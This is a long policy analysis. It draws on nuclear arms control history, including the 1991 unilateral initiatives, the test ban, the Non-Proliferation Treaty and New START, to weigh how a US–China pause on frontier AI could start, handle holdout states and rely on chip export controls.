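By January 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed. In his State of the Union address on 28 January, Bush announced more unconditional cuts, including an end to production of the B-2 bomber after 20 aircraft. He also made an offer conditional on the former Soviet republics giving up all their land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In return, the United States would scrap its newest missiles of this kind, leave one warhead on each of the others and remove about a third of the warheads on its submarines. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, replied the next day. He took over Gorbachev's pledges and somewhat expanded them, according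 to NTI, a research organisation that works on nuclear threats. The two governments wrote a ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads into a treaty, START II, which never entered into force.

According to NTI, perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons were withdrawn from service. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that the whole American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

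### Why Moscow answered within days

Bush acted quickly because he worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. In August 1991 senior officials had detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup failed after three days, but one scholar cited by Bidgood and Revill thinks civilian leaders lost control of the nuclear weapons while it lasted. START had taken more than a decade to negotiate, and nobody could be sure the Soviet Union would survive another negotiation that long. By withdrawing American tactical weapons, Bush gave Gorbachev a reason to bring the Soviet ones back to central storage, where they would be safer.

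Bush also gave up little that his own forces wanted. Bidgood and Revill, drawing on Susan Koch's case study for the National Defense University, report that the navy was already interested in removing nuclear Tomahawk missiles from its surface ships. Bush's national security adviser called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, thought that tactical weapons stationed abroad reassured allies, but pressure to withdraw them was growing within NATO too. On the Soviet side, one official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles during an economic crisis. The savings may have helped persuade the senior officials who doubted that Bush's offer was genuine.

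Both countries kept thousands of long-range warheads, and Bush told Gorbachev by phone that the plan did not affect missile submarines. Even if one country had secretly kept all its nuclear artillery shells, the other could still have destroyed that country in retaliation, so neither needed to trust the other very much about the weapons they were giving up.

The two governments also had practice in dealing with each other. They had just finished destroying their intermediate-range missiles under a 1987 treaty. The day after Gorbachev's speech, their negotiators spent nine hours in Moscow on the practical details, according to the National Security Archive's *Record of the Main Content of Consultations* (1991). Many of Bush's ideas were proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, as the archive explains in *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016),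 and it is easier to get a response to a first step that the other side has already asked for.

### Osgood's theory and a harder test

Scholars often cite 1991 as an example of "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT. The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out this strategy in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He thought that rivals with interests in common often fail to cooperate because each takes the other's offers for tricks. Osgood wanted one side to break the pattern as follows:

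1. It announces a series of conciliatory steps and explains their purpose.
2. It takes the first step on schedule, inviting an answer but not making the step depend on one.
3. It chooses steps that the rival can check and that leave its own ability to retaliate intact.
4. It takes larger risks if the rival responds in kind. If the rival does nothing, it continues with small steps for a while, and if the rival takes advantage, it resists.

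President Kennedy knew Osgood's ideas, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests.

Bush followed Osgood's second rule but only half of the third, since his cuts left America able to retaliate but Moscow could not verify them. The cuts were also sweeping from the start, and relations between the two countries were already good. The case shows how fast two governments that trust each other can disarm, but it offers much less evidence about whether a first step can create trust.

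Gorbachev had tried a unilateral pause in 1985, when relations were much worse. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August and kept extending the halt until February 1987. During those 19 months the United States carried out more than 20 tests. Bidgood and Revill give several reasons why it refused to join. The United States was developing new nuclear weapons, while the Soviet programme had slowed. President Reagan said that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and wanted to keep America from catching up. Some of his officials remembered an earlier Soviet moratorium, which Moscow had abruptly ended in 1961. Gorbachev's private letter also arrived only a day before his public announcement, which made the offer look like propaganda.

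Gorbachev's second halt to nuclear testing, in October 1991, was more successful than his first, in 1985. It prompted members of Congress from both parties to propose a matching halt, which Bush signed into law a year later despite his earlier reluctance. Gorbachev's offer was much the same as before, but by then the Cold War was over and both countries had largely finished modernising their arsenals.

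### Pledges that nobody could check

The 1991 pledges bound both governments politically but not legally, and they gave neither side a right to inspect. In *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991), the CIA estimated that the pledges would destroy almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads, but doubted that Gorbachev could carry them out. American officials later accused Russia of falling short, which Russia denied. Koch wrote in 2018 that it was still uncertain how far the Soviet Union and Russia had carried out the pledges. No treaty limits either country's tactical nuclear weapons today.

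A more recent Russian pledge shows that a promise not to deploy a weapon first means little to a government that thinks the other side has already started. In February 2019, as the United States was leaving the 1987 treaty, Russia promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States believed that Russia had already broken the treaty with such a missile, and showed no interest in the offer until early 2022. Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich, who contributed to Bidgood and Revill's report, argues that it still slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat.

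### What a first step on AI might look like

Several proposals for AI follow part of the 1991 pattern. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their internal AI systems are. This would help prepare for inspections without slowing either country down. Rendall and colleagues favour publishing alignment research even if nobody reciprocates, because every country is safer if the first to deploy superintelligence knows how to align it. Bush had a similar motive in 1991, when he wanted the Soviet Union to have firmer control of its weapons.

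Other proposals concern the use or release of AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly and unilaterally commit to restraint, for example by writing principles about sovereignty into the specifications that its AI models are supposed to follow. A LessWrong post, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, proposes that developers lengthen the time between frontier releases a little at each step, so that none gives up much of its competitive position.

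None of these is a halt that one side begins and the other can match. The following plan illustrates how such a step could work and is not an existing proposal.

1. An American developer switches off a fifth of its compute for 90 days. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the developer loses nine or ten days of progress. If it spares its customers by taking the whole cut from research, and research normally uses half its compute, it loses about 20 days.
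2. It shuts down whole data centres. Outsiders can tell from heat and electricity use whether a site is running, but not whether a running site is training a new model or answering customers' questions.
3. Some weeks beforehand, the US government privately tells Beijing what will happen and asks for a Chinese developer to shut down the same share of its compute for the same time. Asking for an equal share is more realistic than asking for an equal number of chips, since China has far fewer.
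4. The data centres restart after 90 days in any case. If China has answered, both sides shut down two-fifths next time. If it has not, the American developer repeats the first step once and then stops.

A government afraid of losing its lead will want a step it can easily reverse. But Bidgood and Revill recommend steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, because rivals dismiss the other kind as empty talk. The fixed length helps reconcile these aims, because a developer that shuts down for 90 days can restart on schedule but can't recover the lost time.

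A similar initiative for AI would also need someone willing to act voluntarily. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* recommends measures of this kind partly because a president can take them without the legislature's approval. Bush commanded the weapons he withdrew, but companies own the AI data centres, and no American statute was written to let a president shut them down. Anthropic voluntarily gave up some progress with its six-week training delay in November, but nobody in Beijing can see whether a company has delayed a training run.

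### Why 1985 may be the better guide

| | Soviet test halt, 1985 | Bush's initiatives, 1991 | American first step on AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of development | United States building new weapons, Soviet programme slowing | Both had largely finished modernising | Both advancing fast, China some months behind |
| What the first mover gave up | Tests that it seemed to need less than its rival did | Weapons that its forces could spare | Progress at the frontier |
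| Relations | Mistrustful, with a new Soviet leader | Good | Cordial summits, but disputes over chips and distillation |
| Answer | None during the halt | Within eight days | Unknown |

Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral steps work better once weapons development has levelled off and when both sides are at a similar stage. Frontier AI meets neither condition. An American offer to freeze would come from the country that is ahead, and Chinese officials could see it as Reagan saw Gorbachev's offer. Chinese state media have already described Amodei's September proposal in much the same way.

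The size of the step also matters because halting a training run reduces the security of a government that relies on its lead in AI, whereas withdrawing a nuclear artillery shell did not weaken deterrence. The 90-day plan would preserve most of a three-month lead. By Gan's formula, a complete halt could eliminate that lead within three to eight months, so it would break Osgood's third rule unless China stopped too.

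Neither government could count the other's tactical warheads in 1991, but they could tolerate this because a few thousand hidden warheads would not have changed either side's ability to destroy the other. Secrecy could matter more in an AI pause, because a hidden training run might decide who leads in AI. Researchers can also develop better algorithms on the computers that are still running, and satellites would not detect this work.

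Biological weapons are closer to AI in this respect, because much of the same equipment and knowledge can be used for both medicine and warfare. In 1969 President Nixon renounced them without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States destroyed its stocks publicly and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility. The Soviet Union joined the treaty that followed in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme.

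Tong Zhao, another contributor to Bidgood and Revill's report, thinks Moscow and Beijing are now more likely to oppose an arms control measure if Washington proposes it than if a third country does. He cites the 2022 American pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, to which both responded negatively. He suggests that countries outside the rivalry propose such measures, and that governments question a rival's offer in detail instead of dismissing it.

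Reagan did something like this in 1985, when he refused to stop testing but invited Soviet experts to measure an American nuclear test in Nevada. The two countries ran a joint experiment in monitoring tests in 1988, and in 1990 they ratified two older treaties that had been on hold until verification improved. If the United States took a first step on AI and China declined to match it, the two countries could still end up working together on inspection. In the nuclear case, however, joint work began three years after Reagan's invitation, and it took five years to bring a treaty into force.

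## Holdout states in nuclear arms control

Washington and Moscow could settle the 1991 initiatives between themselves. Agreements that need other nuclear-armed states to join have done worse, usually because at least one refused. The four cases below differ mainly in how much depended on the states that stayed out.

### The test ban and its 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids every nuclear explosion. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, and it now has 179 parties, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). It is still not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it first have not done so. These 44 states, listed in an annex, had nuclear power or research reactors when the treaty was negotiated. The 35 that have ratified it include Bangladesh, Peru and others that have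 never had a weapons programme.

| State | Position on the treaty | Last announced test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed, not ratified | 1992 |
| China | Signed, not ratified | 1996 |
| Russia | Ratified in 2000, withdrew its ratification in 2023 | 1990 (Soviet Union) |
| Israel | Signed, not ratified | None |
| Egypt | Signed, not ratified | None |
| Iran | Signed, not ratified | None |
| India | Not signed | 1998 |
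| Pakistan | Not signed | 1998 |
| North Korea | Not signed | 2017 |

American negotiators would have accepted a rule that required the five recognised nuclear powers and a specified number of other states to join, according to The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*. But China insisted that India, Israel and Pakistan also join, and Russia would not join without China.

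India had said that it would let other states adopt the treaty. Negotiators then made the treaty's entry into force depend on ratification by India, which had already declined to join, so its refusal could keep the treaty from taking effect for anyone. India responded by blocking the text at the Conference on Disarmament, the body in Geneva that negotiates such treaties. According to *History of the Treaty*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), India objected mainly that the entry-into-force rule had no precedent and ran against customary international law, and that the treaty set no deadline for the nuclear powers to give up their weapons. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, where India could not block it.

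Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, calls this rule the treaty's "Achilles heel". But the looser rule the Americans preferred would also have kept the treaty out of force, since it too required ratification by the United States and China. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia later withdrew its ratification to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association. If any 44 ratifications had been enough, the treaty would have been in force for years, though mostly among states without nuclear weapons.

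Nuclear testing has nearly stopped even though holdout states have kept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from entering into force. The five recognised nuclear powers carried out more than 2,000 tests between 1945 and 1996, or about 40 a year, according to a United Nations count. Since then there have been fewer than 12, counting devices fired together as one test, and India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out all the announced ones. The five recognised powers have had voluntary moratoria since the 1990s, and India and Pakistan since 1998, according to *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026). The treaty's monitoring network of over 300 stations is already running, and it detected all six North Korean tests.

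The treaty only partly explains why countries stopped testing. The United States, Russia and Britain had stopped before it existed, and the United States had 1,032 tests to learn from. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, recounts that China and France strained the negotiations by announcing that they needed a last round of tests. China then signed the ban after 45 tests in total. A country that is behind may therefore accept a freeze once it has what it thinks it needs.

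The norm against nuclear testing is weakest where breaches are hard to confirm. The United States accuses China of a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, with a force of about 10 tons of TNT, which China denies. The monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events that day, but it cannot confidently identify the cause of anything below about 500 tonnes. On-site inspections might have settled the matter, but they cannot begin until the treaty is in force. Small experiments with better algorithms would be similarly hard to detect under a pause on AI.

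Such suspicions can end a moratorium. In October 2025 Trump ordered American testing on an "equal basis" with Russia and China, though it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. A year later, the US mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reports that many governments argue moratoria cannot replace a binding ban. No state has announced a nuclear test since 2017, but any government observing a moratorium could end it with a single order.

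### The Non-Proliferation Treaty without India, Pakistan and Israel

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Its other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate on disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's participation threshold was much easier to meet than the comprehensive test ban's. The treaty required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other signatories. It took effect in March 1970, 20 months after it opened for signature. It did not require France or China, which already had nuclear weapons and did not join until 1992.

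India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it divides the world into countries that may have nuclear weapons and countries that may not, and puts China in the first group. Pakistan would not give up an option that India had kept. Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, would have had to renounce them. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), but North Korea has continued to build weapons.

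None of these states could prevent the treaty from taking effect, and about 190 others are members. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* attributes the low number of nuclear-armed states mainly to national decisions. The great majority of countries weighed the costs and benefits of a bomb, decided against it and kept to that choice. If so, the treaty's main contribution was to assure each country that its neighbours had decided the same, which is what an agreement needs to do in an assurance game. Many members also relied on American protection. They accepted permanent inferiority in nuclear weapons, but few were competing to build any, so their example is weak evidence of whether a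 country in the middle of a race would accept second place.

The holdouts still helped nuclear weapons spread. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, spurred Pakistan's programme. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment, later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, which helped North Korea to arm. Treaty members responded with export controls, sanctions and deterrence, which limited the damage but did not bring any of the holdouts into the treaty.

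### Fissile material and the consensus rule

Nuclear bombs need fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing these materials for weapons, but three decades later there is still no treaty.

The conference takes every decision by consensus, including procedural ones it has to renew each year, so any member can veto the start of negotiations as well as their result. Johnson traces the rule to American and Soviet insistence in 1978. In the summer of 2009 she thought the conference was about to start negotiating, because it had adopted a work programme that May. Pakistan then refused to let the programme go ahead, and kept refusing in later years. Other states had held up the talks earlier, including China, which wanted parallel negotiations on weapons in space.

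Pakistan objects that a ban on future production of fissile material would leave existing stocks alone, and India's stock is larger. Since 2008 India has also been able to import uranium for its civilian reactors, which frees more of its own uranium for weapons. The two countries have roughly equal numbers of warheads, so Pakistan is worried mainly about how many more India could build after a ban. Pakistan wants the treaty to cover existing stocks, while India, Israel and the five recognised nuclear powers want it to limit only future production.

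If a ban on making new AI chips ignored the chips already in data centres, most of which are outside China, Beijing would have the same complaint as Pakistan.

Johnson suspects that states which demand a particular outcome before talks begin nearly always want no talks. She thinks negotiators should start without preconditions, because their governments' positions can change during the talks. Her main example is the test ban. The five nuclear powers began those negotiations wanting to keep some small tests, but could not agree on how small. Public anger at French testing then helped push them to a complete ban. A complete ban was also a simpler rule than any threshold. In Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiment, a uniform minimum was similarly easier to agree on than tailored deals.

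The large powers have also stopped most production of fissile material for weapons without a treaty. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have all said that they no longer produce it, although stopping was easy for them because they had more than they needed. In April 2026 France was still urging the five recognised nuclear powers to discuss a moratorium.

An agreement with Pakistan alone would probably not solve the problem, because the holdouts' reasons form a chain. Pakistan points to India, India pointed to China to justify its 1998 tests, and China points to the much larger American and Russian arsenals. A pause on AI might face a shorter chain, since so few countries are near the frontier, but a third country could still refuse to stop until the United States and China had given something up.

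### China and the end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each of them to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026, and no other treaty limits their arsenals. In September 2025 President Putin had proposed that both sides keep to its limits informally for another year. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). After the treaty lapsed, the Russian foreign minister said that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. This is a conditional pledge, but no inspectors check whether either side is keeping to the limits.

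The American government wanted a new treaty that included China, as Trump's first administration had. In 2019 China said it would not take part in three-way talks with the United States and Russia (Arms Control Association, *China’s Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START*). It later said it would join only if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level (Mwananchi, *China rejects new US invite to join nuclear talks*). In February 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the demand "neither fair nor reasonable" because the three arsenals were on completely different scales (Zhang, 2026, *China calls arms control talks with US, Russia 'neither fair nor reasonable'*).

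SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimates that China has at least 600 warheads and has added about 100 a year since 2023, according to Prothom Alo's *China rejected calls to enter nuclear talks after US-Russia treaty lapses*. The American stockpile is about 3,700. At its present pace, China would need almost a decade to own as many warheads as New START allowed the United States and Russia each to deploy. The two countries could therefore have kept their own limits for several more years without China and reviewed them as its arsenal grew. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned that if Washington began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could do so faster.

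The limits lapsed for reasons besides China's refusal. An American official also complained that New START did not cover Russia's larger stock of tactical weapons, which he called an "intolerable disadvantage". Trump said in January that he would make a deal with Russia without China. The demand to include China may have been partly an excuse. A government that didn't want to pause AI could use the same excuse by insisting that a country sign when it knew that country would refuse.

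China's position may be softening. Trump called for three-way talks again in September, after Xi's visit to Washington, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026). On 19 November he met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen, where they agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese were willing to stop building if he gave up 2,000 weapons. If that is accurate, China is demanding less than before, because the United States would still have almost three times as many warheads as China. But the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear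 Disarmament?* (2026) criticizes the continued lack of negotiations in December.

China's argument about scale applies only partly to AI. China has far less compute than the United States, so it could object to equal percentage cuts or a freeze on chips for the same reason it objects to nuclear limits. But its best models are only months behind, so a freeze on capability would leave it at a much smaller disadvantage than a freeze on warheads would. China might still refuse, since a few months could matter more in AI than a few hundred warheads do between countries that can already destroy each other.

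### Why one AI holdout could matter more

The Non-Proliferation Treaty can work despite North Korea's nuclear weapons because other nuclear powers can still retaliate, which gives North Korea's leaders good reason not to attack. But the threat of retaliation only deters people who are deciding whether to do harm. It would not stop a government from building a superintelligence that it believed was safe. If that government then lost control of the system, the accident could harm every country, including those that had kept to the pause.

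Scher and colleagues want a halt to cover all countries for this reason. By their standard, an AI treaty that did as well as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has four nuclear-armed states outside it, would have failed. Someone who mainly fears a rival gaining a military advantage can worry less about weak holdouts, since a country several years behind poses little threat of that kind.

Nuclear technology also has a clearer line between civilian and military use. A country can run reactors for electricity without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this distinction, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). AI has no equivalent, since the same chips can serve customers or train a more dangerous model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*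 adds that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that comparing it to nuclear technology makes people too hopeful about controlling the spread of models. Few countries would want to do without AI, while most could do without nuclear weapons at little economic cost.

This objection is strongest against an attempt to control all AI. A pause would restrict only frontier work, which very few countries can do. According to a piece in the online magazine Persuasion, governments could enforce a ban on superintelligence because advanced AI depends on a large, traceable industrial process, including chips that come almost entirely from one Taiwanese company. Dozens of countries could have built a nuclear bomb if they had been determined enough, but if only the United States and China can reach the AI frontier soon, an AI agreement would start with far fewer potential holdouts.

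The organisers of a pause could copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty's threshold for entry into force instead of the test ban's. The agreement would take effect once the United States, China and a set number of any other states had ratified it. This would give the United States and China a veto each, but either could already defeat the pause by continuing development. Naming every country with a large data centre would add dozens of vetoes and gain very little. Scher and colleagues propose offering the other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of peaceful nuclear technology.

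The number of countries able to build frontier AI will grow unless something prevents it, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed and open-weight models give newcomers a starting point. A treaty that was safe while a holdout was weak might therefore become unsafe even if no one breaks it.

Finke considers a scenario in which the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the compute used to train a model. A country outside the agreement, once far behind, then obtains enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. Finke thinks this might count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which under the law of treaties can justify leaving an agreement even if it has no withdrawal clause. He proposes including such a clause, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have roughly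 enough time to stay ahead of the newcomer.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and North Korea's exit shows how a member can abuse such a clause. During an AI pause, a country could legally build data centres, announce that it was leaving and start training as soon as the notice expired. A longer notice period would make this harder, but it would also hold back members who needed to respond to an outsider. Finke chose a four-month notice period, assuming that members cannot reliably foresee or prevent an outsider's build-up of chips. If they could do either, a longer period would be safe.

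## Could a chip supply-chain coalition impose a pause on others?

Countries that pause could worry less about holdouts if they could deny them chips. Advanced AI chips come from a few companies in a few countries, and since 2022 the United States has used that concentration to hold back China. It did this to stay ahead, not to bring about a pause, but the results show what a partial cut-off can do.

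### From design to finished chip

A frontier AI chip depends on five main kinds of work.

1. Design. Engineers lay out billions of transistors, using software that only American and allied companies supply at the advanced level. Nvidia has about 85 per cent of the market for data-centre AI chips, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*.
2. Lithography machines. These print the circuit patterns on silicon with light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns.
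3. Fabrication. A plant builds up the circuits on silicon discs called wafers. Taiwan's TSMC dominates this step. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), by a research firm that follows China's economy, finds that TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres (the smaller the number, the newer the process) is more than 11 times what Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, have at 7 nanometres.
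4. High-bandwidth memory. Stacks of memory chips feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea have about 85 per cent of the market, and Micron of the United States has the rest.
5. Packaging. The processor and its memory go onto a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC does most of this work for Nvidia.

Five governments would have to withhold supplies to cut China off from chips. Taiwan would withhold finished chips and South Korea would withhold memory. China also makes its own chips at SMIC, mostly with foreign machines, so the Netherlands and Japan would have to withhold equipment. The fifth government is the United States, which supplies designs, software, memory and machines. Malaysia, Singapore and other countries that chips pass through would also have to police resale.

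Some of the five might join only under pressure. The MATCH Act, which Congress was considering adding to the year-end defence bill, would use American jurisdiction over foreign companies to make ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron stop servicing restricted machines in Chinese plants. Without spare parts and maintenance, those machines would gradually fail.

A coalition would have much more trouble imposing a pause on the United States. Nvidia can't make its chips without Taiwan and South Korea, but both rely on American military protection and would be very unlikely to risk it to enforce a pause. The easiest target would be a third country if the United States and China acted together against it. Rhodium Group considers China the only country with a credible path to making nearly everything in the AI supply chain by itself, so no other holdout could replace what the two withheld.

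### What Washington restricted and later allowed

| Date | Change in American controls on China |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | Expands the restrictions |
| December 2024 | Expands them again, including to high-bandwidth memory |
| August 2025 | Lets Nvidia and AMD resume some sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
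| December 2025 | Allows sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricts chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* covers the first three steps, and Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, covers the 2025 deals. The H200 decision looked like a large concession, but relatively few of the chips seem to have reached China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that China could buy nearly a million, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own plants would make that year. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had arrived by November. Part of the reason is that Beijing, according to the Carnegie Endowment, had signalled that it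 would make customers keep using Huawei's chips and let foreign ones fill the gaps.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips it was not allowed to buy, as long as they were in another country and had a non-Chinese owner. A new US rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on.

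### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute. If the highest estimate is correct, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

Trade statistics support the claim that smuggling is substantial. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. Such mismatches can have innocent causes, because some countries record where goods were made and others record where they were last shipped from. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, accept this but argue that prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per server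 point to AI chips. They estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, enough power to run roughly a million H100s.

Chip smuggling and chip rental can be hard to tell apart. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba, imported at least 136,000 of them. When Nvidia audited it in late 2025, about 50,000 were missing. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald describes, an online liquor seller's subsidiary sold banned Nvidia servers to a company that distributes drones, which rents them to Moonshot inside China. Moonshot disputes this. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

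The rest is mostly chips that China bought legally or made itself. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Rhodium Group calculates that this kind of capacity could yield processors for between 1.2 million and 6 million of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2027, depending on how many are faulty and how many wafers go to phones instead. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its far more powerful Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

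Memory is probably the tighter limit. Huawei has been drawing on a limited stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory, and CXMT, the Chinese company meant to replace that supply, was only aiming to begin mass production in 2026. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output of AI compute could fall from just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's to around 1 per cent by 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei plans to respond with the Ascend 960, due in 2027, and its own memory, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If that memory works and Huawei can make enough, the 2028 forecast will be far too low.

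### How much compute did the controls cost China?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million. Epoch AI's lower figure of 5 per cent leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

Nobody knows how much computing power China would have had without the controls, but chip orders and spending give some indication. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s once sales became legal, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so those orders would have raised China's total from the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s to 4.8 million. American AI companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times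 as much in 2025. If the ratio had stayed at five, Chinese companies would have spent twice what they did in 2025.

Taken at face value, these clues imply that China has 40 to 50 per cent less compute than it would otherwise have had. The loss may well be smaller, since buyers over-order scarce chips, Beijing discouraged some purchases, and American spending would have boomed anyway.

The controls could become more effective. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, and an end to H200 sales, would double the American advantage in compute from six times to twelve times in 2027. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, the advantage would peak at seven times and fall to between three and five times by 2030.

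### Slowed or spurred?

Chinese developers say the chip shortage hurts them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gap with the United States was mainly in compute, and that Chinese companies were "far from being able to train" models as large as the biggest American ones. He may have had a reason to stress the shortage, since investors might pay for more chips, but Alibaba and Zhipu have made similar admissions. David Feith, a former State Department official who defends the controls, calculates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

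Yet the best Chinese models were only about three months behind in late 2026. Rhodium Group attributes the small gap to better algorithms, distillation and evasion of the controls. So far, the controls have greatly reduced China's compute but have reduced its models' capabilities much less.

The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* grants that export controls bought time but argues that they also created a competitor by pushing Chinese companies to build an industry independent of the West. Recent figures fit this argument. Since mid-2024, the Chinese sales of the five leading foreign makers of chipmaking equipment have fallen by about 3 per cent a year, while the five leading Chinese makers have grown by 36 per cent a year. The Chinese company CXMT's share of the world's capacity to make ordinary memory chips has risen from 10 to over 16 per cent since 2024.

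The Carnegie Endowment replies that Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency long predates the restrictions on AI chips. China's cool response to the H200 also suggests that selling it chips no longer weakens that drive. But that response doesn't show how strong the drive would have been without the 2022 controls. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says those controls "turbocharged" the drive.

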